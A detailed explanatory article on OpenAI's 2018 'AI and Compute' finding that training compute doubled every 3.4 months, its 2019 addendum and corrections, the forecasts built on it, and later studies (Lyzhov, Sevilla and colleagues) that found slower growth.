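# "AI and Compute": OpenAI's 2018 finding that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, and its revisions

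## The 2018 measurement and the 2019 addendum

On 16 May 2018, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and compute*, a blog post estimating how much computation had been used to train some of the best-known AI systems since 2012. They found that the amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold over that period, while computer chips had improved far more slowly. The 3.4-month figure soon became standard in arguments about how quickly powerful AI might arrive, though later studies, with more systems and more years of data, found slower growth.

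The systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting those numbers until it does its task well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A FLOP here is one addition or one multiplication. Because the counts run to twenty digits or more, Amodei and Hernandez used *petaflop/s-days*, a unit that measures an amount of computation rather than a speed, much as a kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second, which is 10^15 × 86,400, or about 8.64 × 10^19.

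A *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. The usual comparison is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. People often use the term loosely for growth in computing power in general.

### Which systems they measured

OpenAI's post assumes that AI advances through better algorithms, more data and more compute. Progress in the first two is hard to track, so Amodei and Hernandez measured compute, which is easy to quantify. They acknowledged that important breakthroughs still happened on modest hardware.

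"AI and Compute" tracked the compute used to train each model, rather than the speed of the best chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because OpenAI thought this number was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. A company may own an enormous number of chips and still be unable to use them all to train one network. The job has to be split into pieces that run in parallel, and for much of the 2010s neither the hardware nor the training methods allowed much splitting.

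The graph includes systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough information available to estimate how much. Fifteen systems appear, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the game-playing systems that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced in late 2017. In between are more image classifiers, some translation and speech systems, and OpenAI's own player of the video game Dota 2.

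These criteria leave much to judgement. "A lot of compute for their time" has no threshold, and one of the fifteen seems not to meet it. DQN, a 2013 DeepMind network that learned to play Atari games, used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's own calculation, about a two-hundredth of what AlexNet had used the year before. Including such a low point so early in the period makes the fitted trend line steeper.

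An appendix lists other well-known results that were left out of the quantitative analysis because they used so little compute. One is the Transformer, the network design used in modern language models. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, slightly less than the image classifier VGG took in 2014. AlphaGo Zero came four months after the Transformer and, if it really used 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, took around 1,700 petaflop/s-days. The trend therefore describes the projects that used the most compute, and a researcher with a good idea in 2017 did not necessarily need that growth in compute.

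### Two ways to estimate compute

Amodei and Hernandez aimed to count the operations each training run actually performed, rather than assume that chips ran at their listed peak speed, which real programs rarely approach. They counted an addition and a multiplication as separate operations, gave each the same weight regardless of numerical precision, and excluded ensembles, which are groups of networks whose answers are combined.

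They had two methods, and AlexNet's makers had published enough for either one.

The first is to count operations in the network itself. OpenAI put AlexNet at about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for each image. Each step is two operations, hence a factor of 2. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each number, and this costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass through the network. Together they make a factor of 3. The training set held 1.2 million images, and training went through the whole set 90 times. Multiply it all out:

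0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations

OpenAI printed 4.7 × 10^17, presumably from inputs it had rounded less, which comes to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

The second method works from the hardware. AlexNet trained for between five and six days on two GTX 580s. These are graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips built for video games that happen to suit neural networks because they do many operations at once. Each had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. From their own experience, Amodei and Hernandez assumed that training reaches about a third of a GPU's peak (for ordinary processors they assumed 17%). Then:

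2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

The published figure is 0.0058, because OpenAI rounded an intermediate step. Either way the two methods land within 10% of each other.

They preferred the first method and used it for most of the papers. For a significant minority they had only chip time to go on. Where they could do both, they did, and the appendix has five such pairs:

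| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing networks | 22 | 31 |

No pair differs by more than a factor of about 1.4. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, and on this evidence their estimates seem at least that accurate, perhaps a little more so. The calculations do contain some errors. For example, the inputs printed for Seq2Seq's operation count multiply to 0.13 petaflop/s-days, about 50% more than the printed result of 0.085, though this is still within the margin they allowed.

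Some points are much less certain than these five. For Google's Neural Machine Translation system, the chip time in the research paper gives about 2.4 petaflop/s-days. The production version trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data, but went through it once rather than ten times. It therefore used between 10 and 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez took the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and arrived at 79 petaflop/s-days. The choice of multiplier alone could put this estimate off by a factor of 3 in either direction.

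The worked examples also leave out AlphaGo Zero, even though it is the top end of the 300,000-fold comparison. AI Impacts recorded the finding the day after the post in a reference page, *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), and noted that it had not verified the calculations.

### The headline arithmetic

The two headline figures, a 300,000-fold rise and a 3.4-month doubling time, are consistent. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18.2 doublings, which take about 62 months at 3.4 months each. AlexNet dates from September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, 61 months later. A 3.4-month doubling time also means growth by a factor of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5, every year, which Amodei and Hernandez rounded to "roughly a factor of 10".

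The 300,000-fold rise matches a 3.4-month doubling time only if the period ends at the last system on the graph, but journalists tended to extend it to the date of writing. The iTnews report *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* spread the rise over six years, and Hao (2019), in *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*, spread it over seven. Taken literally, those periods would give doubling times of 4.0 and 4.6 months.

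Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, distinguished the 3.4-month doubling time from the 300,000-fold increase. The 300,000-fold increase compares only two systems, AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. The doubling time describes growth from year to year and depends on every system in the fit. To get it, one plots compute against date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and calculates it from the slope of the line that best fits the points.

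If the compute estimates for AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero were each wrong by a factor of 3, in opposite directions, the true ratio between them could be as low as 33,000 or as high as 2.7 million. The implied doubling time would still only range from about 4.1 to 2.9 months, because an error of a few-fold is small beside a rise of more than five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Measurement error of the kind OpenAI admitted to therefore could not have created or hidden the trend. But the choice of systems and years could have distorted the result considerably, because it rested on fifteen hand-picked points over five years.

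### What drove the growth, and whether it would last

Amodei and Hernandez credited the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for it. They gave less credit to hardware that did more operations per dollar, including GPUs and TPUs, Google's chips designed specifically for neural networks.

The inputs used in "AI and Compute" support this. AlexNet used 2 GPUs for 5.5 days. Neural Architecture Search, a Google project in which one program designed and tested 12,800 networks, used 800 GPUs for 28 days. By the chip-time method, Neural Architecture Search took about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. The number of chips accounts for a factor of 400, the longer running time for a factor of 5, and the speed of each chip for less than a factor of 3.

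OpenAI divided the history into four eras along the same lines:

- Before 2012, researchers seldom used GPUs for machine learning, which put every result on the graph more or less out of reach.
- From 2012 to 2014, few had the infrastructure to train on many GPUs. Most results came from one to eight of them and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
- From 2014 to 2016, the big results used 10 to 100 faster GPUs and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. The standard way of sharing the work, which gives each chip a different batch of examples, had diminishing returns, so larger runs bought little.
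- In 2016 and 2017, new methods loosened that limit, at least for some applications. Researchers learned to train on huge batches and to search over many network designs at once. They also used "expert iteration", in which a slow search finds good moves and a network learns to imitate them. TPUs and faster connections between chips helped as well.

Amodei and Hernandez were cautious about predicting whether the trend would continue, but they saw reasons it might. Several startups were promising chips that would do many more operations per watt within a year or two. The gains from new ways of running chips in parallel could in principle multiply each other. Spending had room to grow, since they believed that the largest training runs used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their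 neural-network computing for inference, meaning the use of finished models, and could switch some of those chips to training. But cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency.

"AI and Compute" concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term, and that it might continue for "several more years". It did not predict that the trend would continue, and it added that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last or what would come of it. It argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability was sufficient reason to start addressing safety and malicious use at once.

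### The corrected text

The original May 2018 post differs slightly from the version now on OpenAI's site. AI Impacts copied the opening paragraph on 17 May. In that copy, the doubling time is 3.5 months, and Moore's law has an 18-month doubling period, which would have produced 12-fold growth since 2012. Those figures are now 3.4 months, two years and 7-fold.

The first change only corrects the rounding. The same copy preserves the original graph's caption, which gives the fitted line's doubling time as 3.43 months, so 3.4 was the better rounding and the data didn't need to change. The second change replaces one popular version of Moore's law with another. Over about five and a half years, an 18-month doubling gives roughly 12-fold growth and a two-year doubling roughly 7-fold. Both are so far below the 300,000-fold growth in training compute that the choice hardly affects the comparison.

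OpenAI flagged the change with a footnote marker labelled "correction", which appears on the sentence about Moore's law in a copy of the post from OpenAI's news feed. The date of the change is less certain. Carey still gave 3.5 months in July 2018, as did the forum post *On AI and Compute* the following year. The new wording was in place by 10 November 2019, when the technology column *The post-exponential era of AI and Moore's Law* (2019) quoted it. OpenAI had updated the analysis that same week, adding a graph that compared a two-year doubling with a 3.4-month one, so the correction may well have come with the update. Older writing that cites 3.5 months refers to the same measurement.

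### The 2019 addendum

The 2019 addendum, by four OpenAI staff (Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever), extended the graph back to 1959. Judging by the graph's labels, they added eleven older systems. The first is the perceptron, an early neural network with a single trainable layer. The others are NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text; ALVINN, which learned to steer a vehicle; TD-Gammon, which played backgammon; and then a series of speech and handwriting recognisers ending just before AlexNet.

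OpenAI used the same method as before, and where possible rebuilt the old networks in code and used software to count the operations. But many of the old papers omitted details of the computers used, and machine designs had varied a lot, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude for these systems.

The longer graph bends at 2012. From 1959 to 2012, the compute behind these results doubled about every two years, in step with Moore's law. After that it doubled every 3.4 months. Hao's headline described this as "seven times faster", which is the ratio of the two doubling times, 24 months to 3.4. (The 7-fold growth in OpenAI's opening paragraph is a different figure, the growth Moore's law would have produced since 2012.) The ratio understates the change in annual growth, which rose from about 41% to more than 1,000%.

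Sastry and colleagues said it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion about the cause of the bend from the data alone. They thought it probably reflected both the limits on how much compute researchers could use for such results and how willing they were to spend on bigger experiments.

OpenAI also noted in the addendum that the graph shows no sign of the "AI winters", when funding for AI dried up, and took this to mean that the winters had little effect on the compute used for training. The evidence for that is thin. The graph has no system between the perceptron and NETtalk, which dates from the late 1980s, so it could not show a dip during the lean years of the 1970s. It also covers only systems that learn from data. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this excludes expert systems, which ran on hand-written rules and drew much of the investment in the earlier period, so the graph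 would not show a collapse in spending on them.

The addendum added no newer models to the graph. Hao noticed that it lacked Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2, language models released since the original post, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Sastry and colleagues described the fast era as running "from 2012 to now", but their newest data point was AlphaZero, by then almost two years old, so they did not test whether the 3.4-month trend had held through 2018 and 2019. They said they were very uncertain about the future, and repeated that it was hard to be confident the rapid growth would stop.

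They recommended that policymakers consider more funding for academic work, because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for universities. OpenAI had already argued for this in testimony to the US Congress that year. It had also proposed to NIST, the federal standards agency, dedicated computing clusters on which universities and companies could jointly benchmark AI systems and assess their safety. Hao cited others with similar concerns. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, had warned in June that rising costs were pushing AI research into private hands, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle wanted every paper to state what its model had cost to train.

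## Forecasts built on the 3.4-month figure, 2018 to 2022

On 26 June 2018, six weeks after "AI and Compute" appeared, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, cited its figures in testimony to two US House subcommittees. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be in reach sooner than people commonly expected. OpenAI used the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By December, another researcher had used the same figures to argue that AI progress would probably slow down.

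### Brockman's case for near-term AGI

Brockman told the subcommittees that the computing power behind AI was growing at a rate nobody had seen before. According to the hearing transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives, he said "we expect this to continue for the next five years", using only proven hardware. He compared the growth to a phone battery whose life had gone from one day to 800 years and would reach 100 million years after five more years of growth. These battery figures are consistent with OpenAI's growth figures. A 300,000-fold rise turns one day into about 820 years, and five more years of doubling every 3.5 months (OpenAI's figure before the correction) multiplies that by about 145,000, to about 119 million years.

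This was a firmer prediction than OpenAI had made in May, when it said only that the trend might last several more years. Brockman was more careful in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*. He said that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and was tracking over 45 hardware startups, but for the next five years he predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year", which could mean growth much slower than tenfold.

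Brockman gave no date for AGI, but he argued that compute would grow so much and so quickly that nobody could be confident about what it would make possible. Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why this differed so much from the view of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Its witness, Timothy Persons, had just testified that general AI was unlikely for decades, if it came at all. Brockman answered that while the hardware growth lasted "we're in a fog" and "we can't rule it out". Persons did not dispute the compute figures, but he thought human intelligence was much harder to imitate, especially when nobody had properly defined it. They disagreed about what more compute would make possible, which OpenAI's graph does not measure.

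OpenAI kept making the case that autumn. The abstract for Brockman's September talk, posted on O'Reilly's conference site, mentions the 3.5-month doubling and includes how to plan for safe AGI as a topic. Synced (2018) reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told a conference in November that the company had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that near-term AGI "should be taken as a serious possibility".

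### How long anyone could pay

Carey asked in July 2018 how long the trend could last before it became unaffordable. To answer this, he needed the cost of the largest experiment so far, the rate at which that cost was rising, and the most that anyone would spend.

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, based on two rough calculations. For the first, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. The second used Google's public rental price, at which the final training run would have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were a tenth of that, so he estimated $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment.

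At a 3.5-month doubling time, compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years. Its price was falling tenfold every 4 years on the long-run trend, or every 12 years on the more recent one. Falling prices therefore offset only a small part of the growth, and Carey calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

He set the private ceiling at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. He set the government ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took. Spending would have to grow tenfold 3.3 times to get from $10 million to $20 billion, which he estimated would take about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Reaching $200 billion would require 4.3 tenfold increases and take 5 to 6 years.

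Carey mistakenly entered 0.97 years per tenfold increase into the formula as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. With that fixed, the cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, and companies reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.2 years and the government in 4.5 to 5.5. His conclusion easily withstands the correction. It would also hold if his guess at AlphaGo Zero's cost were three times too high or too low, which would move the dates by only about half a year.

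New hardware that made compute a thousand times cheaper, over and above the usual improvement, would buy another three or four years. That is how Carey reached his outer limit of ten years, beyond which the economy itself would have to grow about tenfold a year. All of these are upper bounds, since companies could lose interest much earlier. He called Brockman's five-year forecast "bold", because on his model no company could keep up by then, and the government could manage at most one more year. (Brockman later testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, as the research group Epoch AI reported, though that covers all the company's computing and not one experiment.)

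### The brain as a yardstick

A trend that has to end within a few years could still matter a great deal if it reaches some important level first. Carey based the candidates for that level on the human brain.

The median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a brain was 10^18 operations a second, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Simulating a brain from birth to adulthood, which is 18 years or 6,570 days, would take 6.6 million petaflop/s-days, which Carey rounded to 7 million. He put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, so the simulation would need about 3,500 times as much compute. At the 2018 growth rate, the largest experiments would reach that size in just under three and a half years, about when companies would start to run out of money.

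AI systems learn more slowly than people, so he also calculated a more demanding version. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, or 285 years of play at an hour a game. He also considered simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems, which would require running 10^25 neurons for a billion years.

| What the computer simulates | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | When the trend would reach it |
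|---|---|---|
| 18 years of a brain, lowest estimate | 200 | Already passed |
| 18 years of a brain, median estimate | 7 million | Within 3.5 years |
| 285 years of a brain, median estimate | About 100 million | 14 months after that |
| 18 years of a brain, highest estimate | 7 × 10^13 | Not before the money runs out |
| Evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | Not for decades |

The brain estimates differ by a factor of more than 10^11. Even growing tenfold a year, compute would take over a decade to get from the lowest estimate to the highest, so the choice of estimate affects the forecast date far more than budgets or chip prices do. Simulating a brain may also take much more computation than the brain uses to think, in which case the milestones are too high.

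A bigger problem is that passing a milestone produces adult-level intelligence only if the AI's learning algorithm is about as efficient as the brain's, with similar data and built-in knowledge. Carey stated this condition but had no evidence that anyone was close to meeting it. He thought AGI could come before or after the 285-year milestone. As a simpler check, he suggested asking whether AGI is as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero is to AlexNet. Anyone who thinks it is further away should expect AGI to take more than six years.

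### Garfinkel's reply

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, published in December 2018, Garfinkel thought that most people had drawn the wrong lesson. If compute had grown faster than they believed, they had been overestimating how much progress each increase in compute produced. For the reasons Carey gave, they had also been overestimating how long the growth could last. Garfinkel concluded that if compute is a main driver of progress, as OpenAI assumed, people should expect progress to slow fairly soon, with AI still disappointingly far from AGI.

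To see the size of the first effect, suppose someone in 2017 assumed that training compute had followed Moore's law since AlexNet. This person would have attributed five years of progress to about two and a half doublings. OpenAI counted eighteen doublings for the same progress, so each one contributed about a seventh as much as this person had thought.

Garfinkel regarded this as the normal way to read such data. When spending on drug development rises exponentially but the flow of new drugs stays flat, people in the industry worry, and he asked why AI should be different. He also pointed out that OpenAI's data covers only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical talented researcher, the trend has little bearing on it.

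He considered one good reason to treat AI differently, which is essentially Carey's. If some threshold amount of compute would be nearly enough to train systems that can do much of what humans do, then low returns so far don't matter much, and with faster growth the threshold would be reached sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. This argument requires an estimate of the threshold that doesn't depend on recent returns, as well as reasons to think that growth will reach it before the money runs out and that compute is most of what is missing.

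Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three convincing, and Carey's numbers mostly support his doubt. Carey's estimate has an enormous range, and its median is only just within a company's budget. The numbers don't show whether compute is most of what is missing. Garfinkel added that even a successful threshold argument mainly changes how soon near-term AGI would come, if it is coming, and that OpenAI's data alone shouldn't make anyone much more confident that it is.

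In 2018, neither side had measured how much AI systems improved with more compute. Garfinkel inferred it from how impressive AI results looked. In January 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Amodei published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured this for language models. The group trained models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a power law as compute grew, with each doubling of compute cutting the error by roughly 3%.

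That is a small return, as Garfinkel would have expected. But it was steady over many orders of magnitude, so there was no sign that extra compute was about to stop helping, and companies could now predict part of the benefit of a larger training run. This seems to weaken his case somewhat but doesn't refute it, because nobody knew how much lower the error had to go before a model could do most human work, and the scaling laws don't make the growth in compute more affordable.

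### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made a detailed threshold argument in a draft report usually called "biological anchors". The report estimates when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI's guide to the report separates the question of how much compute the training would take from the question of when that much would be available.

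Cotra estimated the requirement using six hypotheses, or anchors. One is the computation a brain performs while growing up, and another is all the computation nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history. Three more assume a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain, and differ in how long it has to act before it learns whether it did well. The last uses the size of the human genome. With 2020 methods, the median requirements range from about 10^28 operations for the lifetime anchor to 10^41 for evolution. She gave the six anchors 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low. The combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*.

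Cotra estimated the compute available in each year by multiplying three quantities: the operations a dollar buys, the most anyone will spend on one training run, and the improvement in algorithms since 2020 (Heim, 2021, *Transformative AI and Compute*). For example, she assumed that in 2025 the most expensive run would cost $1 billion and each dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 operations, for a total of 4 × 10^26 operations. The probability that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the share of the requirements distribution below that year's total, after allowing for better algorithms. In her forecast, this probability passes 50% in the early 2050s.

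Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors model does not extend OpenAI's 3.4-month trend. Its growth rate for training compute follows from her assumptions about prices and spending, and is much slower than OpenAI's. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, might suggest otherwise, because it describes her as finding that compute had grown at a constant rate for years and was on track to continue.

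Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending would double every two years and the price of compute would halve every two and a half. Over the 15 years to 2040, that gives 13.5 doublings of training compute, 7.5 from spending and 6 from price, or one about every 13 months. At 3.4 months each, 13.5 doublings would take less than four years. Cotra and Carey used the same ceiling on spending, 1% of GDP, but Carey's trend reaches it by 2024, while Cotra's spending doesn't reach it until the 2040s.

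Cotra's model drew on a different OpenAI measurement. A 2020 paper by Tom Brown and Hernandez, who co-wrote the 2018 post, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 16 months as algorithms improved. Cotra started from this figure but slowed the halving to roughly every two to three years, reasoning that progress on a narrow benchmark is probably easier than progress towards transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model, and according to Astral Codex Ten it turned out to be her most damaging mistake.

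### Lohn and Musser extend the line

In a January 2022 paper also called *AI and Compute*, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) extended OpenAI's trend line to see when its projections would become absurd.

They priced compute at what Google charged to rent its TPUs, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran constantly at their advertised peak, which is a generous assumption. By the end of 2021 the line called for a model trained with just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would cost over $450 million. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known large model of the time, was already below the line. If prices stayed constant, the cost of the line's largest model would pass some well-known sums on these dates:

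| Comparison | Cost | Date passed |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP | About $450 billion | October 2024 |
| Entire US GDP | | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure assumes spending of 2.2% of GDP a year, about four times the share Carey used. With compute doubling every 3.4 months, that makes only seven months' difference.

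Falling compute prices would also extend the trend only slightly. Each halving of the price allows one more doubling, which takes 3.4 months. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the date when the projected cost reaches GDP would move from June to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027. Even four years may have been optimistic, since Lohn and Musser found almost no recent improvement. At full precision, Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. Chips had become faster for AI mostly by doing less precise arithmetic, and there is a limit to how much precision a network can lose.

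They expected the trend to end within two or three years. This is a strong argument against a continued 3.4-month doubling time but a weak one against slower growth, which would take many more years to reach the same costs.

Besides money, they examined the supply of chips as a limit. They estimated from Nvidia's sales that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. They knew this was probably too high, because it assumed that data-centre chips cost no more than the ones in gaming PCs. Even so, if the trend continued, a model in December 2025 would need every one of those chips in every data centre for three years, about as long as the chips last. A tenfold error in the supply estimate would move that date by only a year.

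The remaining limit was the difficulty of getting so many chips to work together. In 2018 OpenAI had credited much of the growth to researchers getting better at this. But by 2021 the largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so engineers had to split the network across chips as well as the data. For Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Nvidia and Microsoft, they spread each copy over 280 GPUs in 35 servers and ran eight copies at once on different data. The chips constantly exchange results, and at large enough scales they spend much of their time waiting. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts they cited doubted that engineers could split the work much further.

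Using OpenAI's scaling equations, they also estimated that training a model a hundred times the size of GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about $200 million. A large company could afford that if its engineers could get the chips to work together. Models could therefore still grow much larger, but not as quickly as before.

Like Garfinkel, they doubted that anything else would fully make up the difference. Between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance by a factor of 25, while the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold. They expected progress to depend more on algorithms from then on, and advised policymakers to fund efforts to attract and train researchers instead of trying to outspend rivals on computing power.

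## Why studies of 2021 and 2022 found slower growth

In April 2021, nine months before Lohn and Musser's paper, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to OpenAI's graph and found that the trend had not continued. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the three years before that. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) restates Lyzhov's result by noting that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. By Lyzhov's estimate, a model on the trend line in 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

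The result depended partly on AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 operations, which assumed that 600 agents each trained for the full 14 days, would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov relied on DeepMind's later description, in which 12 agents trained for 44 days, and estimated about a twelfth as many operations, close to AlphaGo Zero's total.

Lohn and Musser, by contrast, wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, though their own figures suggest slower growth. They put GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days when the trend line was at 20,000 on its release date, a 5.5-fold shortfall equal to about eight months' growth at that rate. They also counted a 600,000-fold rise from AlexNet to GPT-3, which is one doubling every 4.8 months.

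The 5.5-fold gap between GPT-3 and the line that Lohn and Musser used looks small on a logarithmic graph covering many orders of magnitude. The line also ran far below AlphaGo Zero. If it reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days in May 2020, it must have passed about 36 in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero took around 1,860. GPT-3 could therefore land fairly near the line even though the record for training compute had only about doubled since AlphaGo Zero. A line that started at AlphaGo Zero would have reached about a million petaflop/s-days by May 2020, nearly 300 times what GPT-3 took.

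Lohn (2023) returned to the question in *Scaling AI* and reached a conclusion closer to Lyzhov's. According to CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, compute for the largest models grew steeply through most of the 2010s but appears to have grown more slowly since 2020.

### The 2022 dataset

Lyzhov had seven new data points, compared with fifteen in OpenAI's earlier set. In February 2022, Sevilla and colleagues published a larger dataset of 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022.

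Epoch AI now presents the paper as its own work, but the paper came out before the organisation was founded. The six authors worked at six different institutions. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates its founding to April 2022, and its *Announcing Epoch* names all six among the seven founding members.

To count as a milestone, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement in performance, or a notable practical use. Sevilla and colleagues chose systems from 2020 onwards by judgement because there had been little time for them to collect citations.

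None of these criteria concerns compute, so a system trained with little compute could enter the newer dataset if enough people cited it. Sevilla and colleagues removed only five systems for using unusually little compute. OpenAI, by contrast, had looked for systems that "used a lot of compute for their time".

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) estimated compute by OpenAI's two methods and counted only the final training run. When it worked from chip time, it often assumed GPUs ran at 10% of their peak speed, according to Epoch AI's summary of the paper. OpenAI had usually assumed 33%. A lower assumption gives lower estimates, but it doesn't change the growth rate if it applies equally to early and late systems.

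Like OpenAI, they calculated doubling times from the slopes of fitted lines. If the slope is in orders of magnitude per year, then:

doubling time in months = 12 × log10(2) / slope ≈ 3.6 / slope

A slope of 0.63, for example, gives 5.7 months.

They used a method called the bootstrap to calculate the uncertainty. They drew 1,000 random samples from their systems, with some systems appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and fitted a line to each. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random factor between a half and two, to allow for measurement error. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. These are their main results:

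| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 |

For the years before 2010, OpenAI's two-year doubling time lies inside the paper's interval. (The paper's text also gives 18 and 20 months for this period.) After 2010, the paper's doubling time of 5.7 months means that compute grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year, far less than the 11.5 in OpenAI's trend. Starting the fast period in 2012, with AlexNet, barely changes this growth rate.

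### Regular-scale and large-scale systems

OpenAI had fitted a single trend to its data after 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues thought they could see two. From late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, a few systems from large companies used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as expected from the main trend. Sevilla and colleagues called these systems large-scale and the others regular-scale.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then set a threshold to match. A system counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it.

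They listed 13 systems that could reasonably be classed as either large-scale or regular-scale, including OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, and the image generator DALL-E. That is a lot, since the large-scale group had only 16 to 20 systems, depending on the analysis. To see how much this mattered, they lowered the threshold for that group to 0.54, which expanded it from 20 systems to 32. The large-scale doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, and the regular-scale one from 6.0 to 6.7.

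The growth rates are therefore not very sensitive to the threshold. But this doesn't show that there are two kinds of system, because a single broad scatter of points could also give stable rates when the threshold changes slightly. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction.

Their figures also suggest that the groups were converging. In the fits that begin in 2016, the gap between the large-scale and regular-scale lines shrinks from a factor of more than 1,000 to about 30 by 2022. At those growth rates, regular-scale systems would catch up in a little over five years, which makes it less likely that large-scale systems were a lasting category of their own.

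### The same period, measured again

Epoch AI said the result showed that compute had grown more slowly than previously reported. It said that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overstated the pace of development by about a factor of two. This could easily give the impression that OpenAI had measured the growth wrongly.

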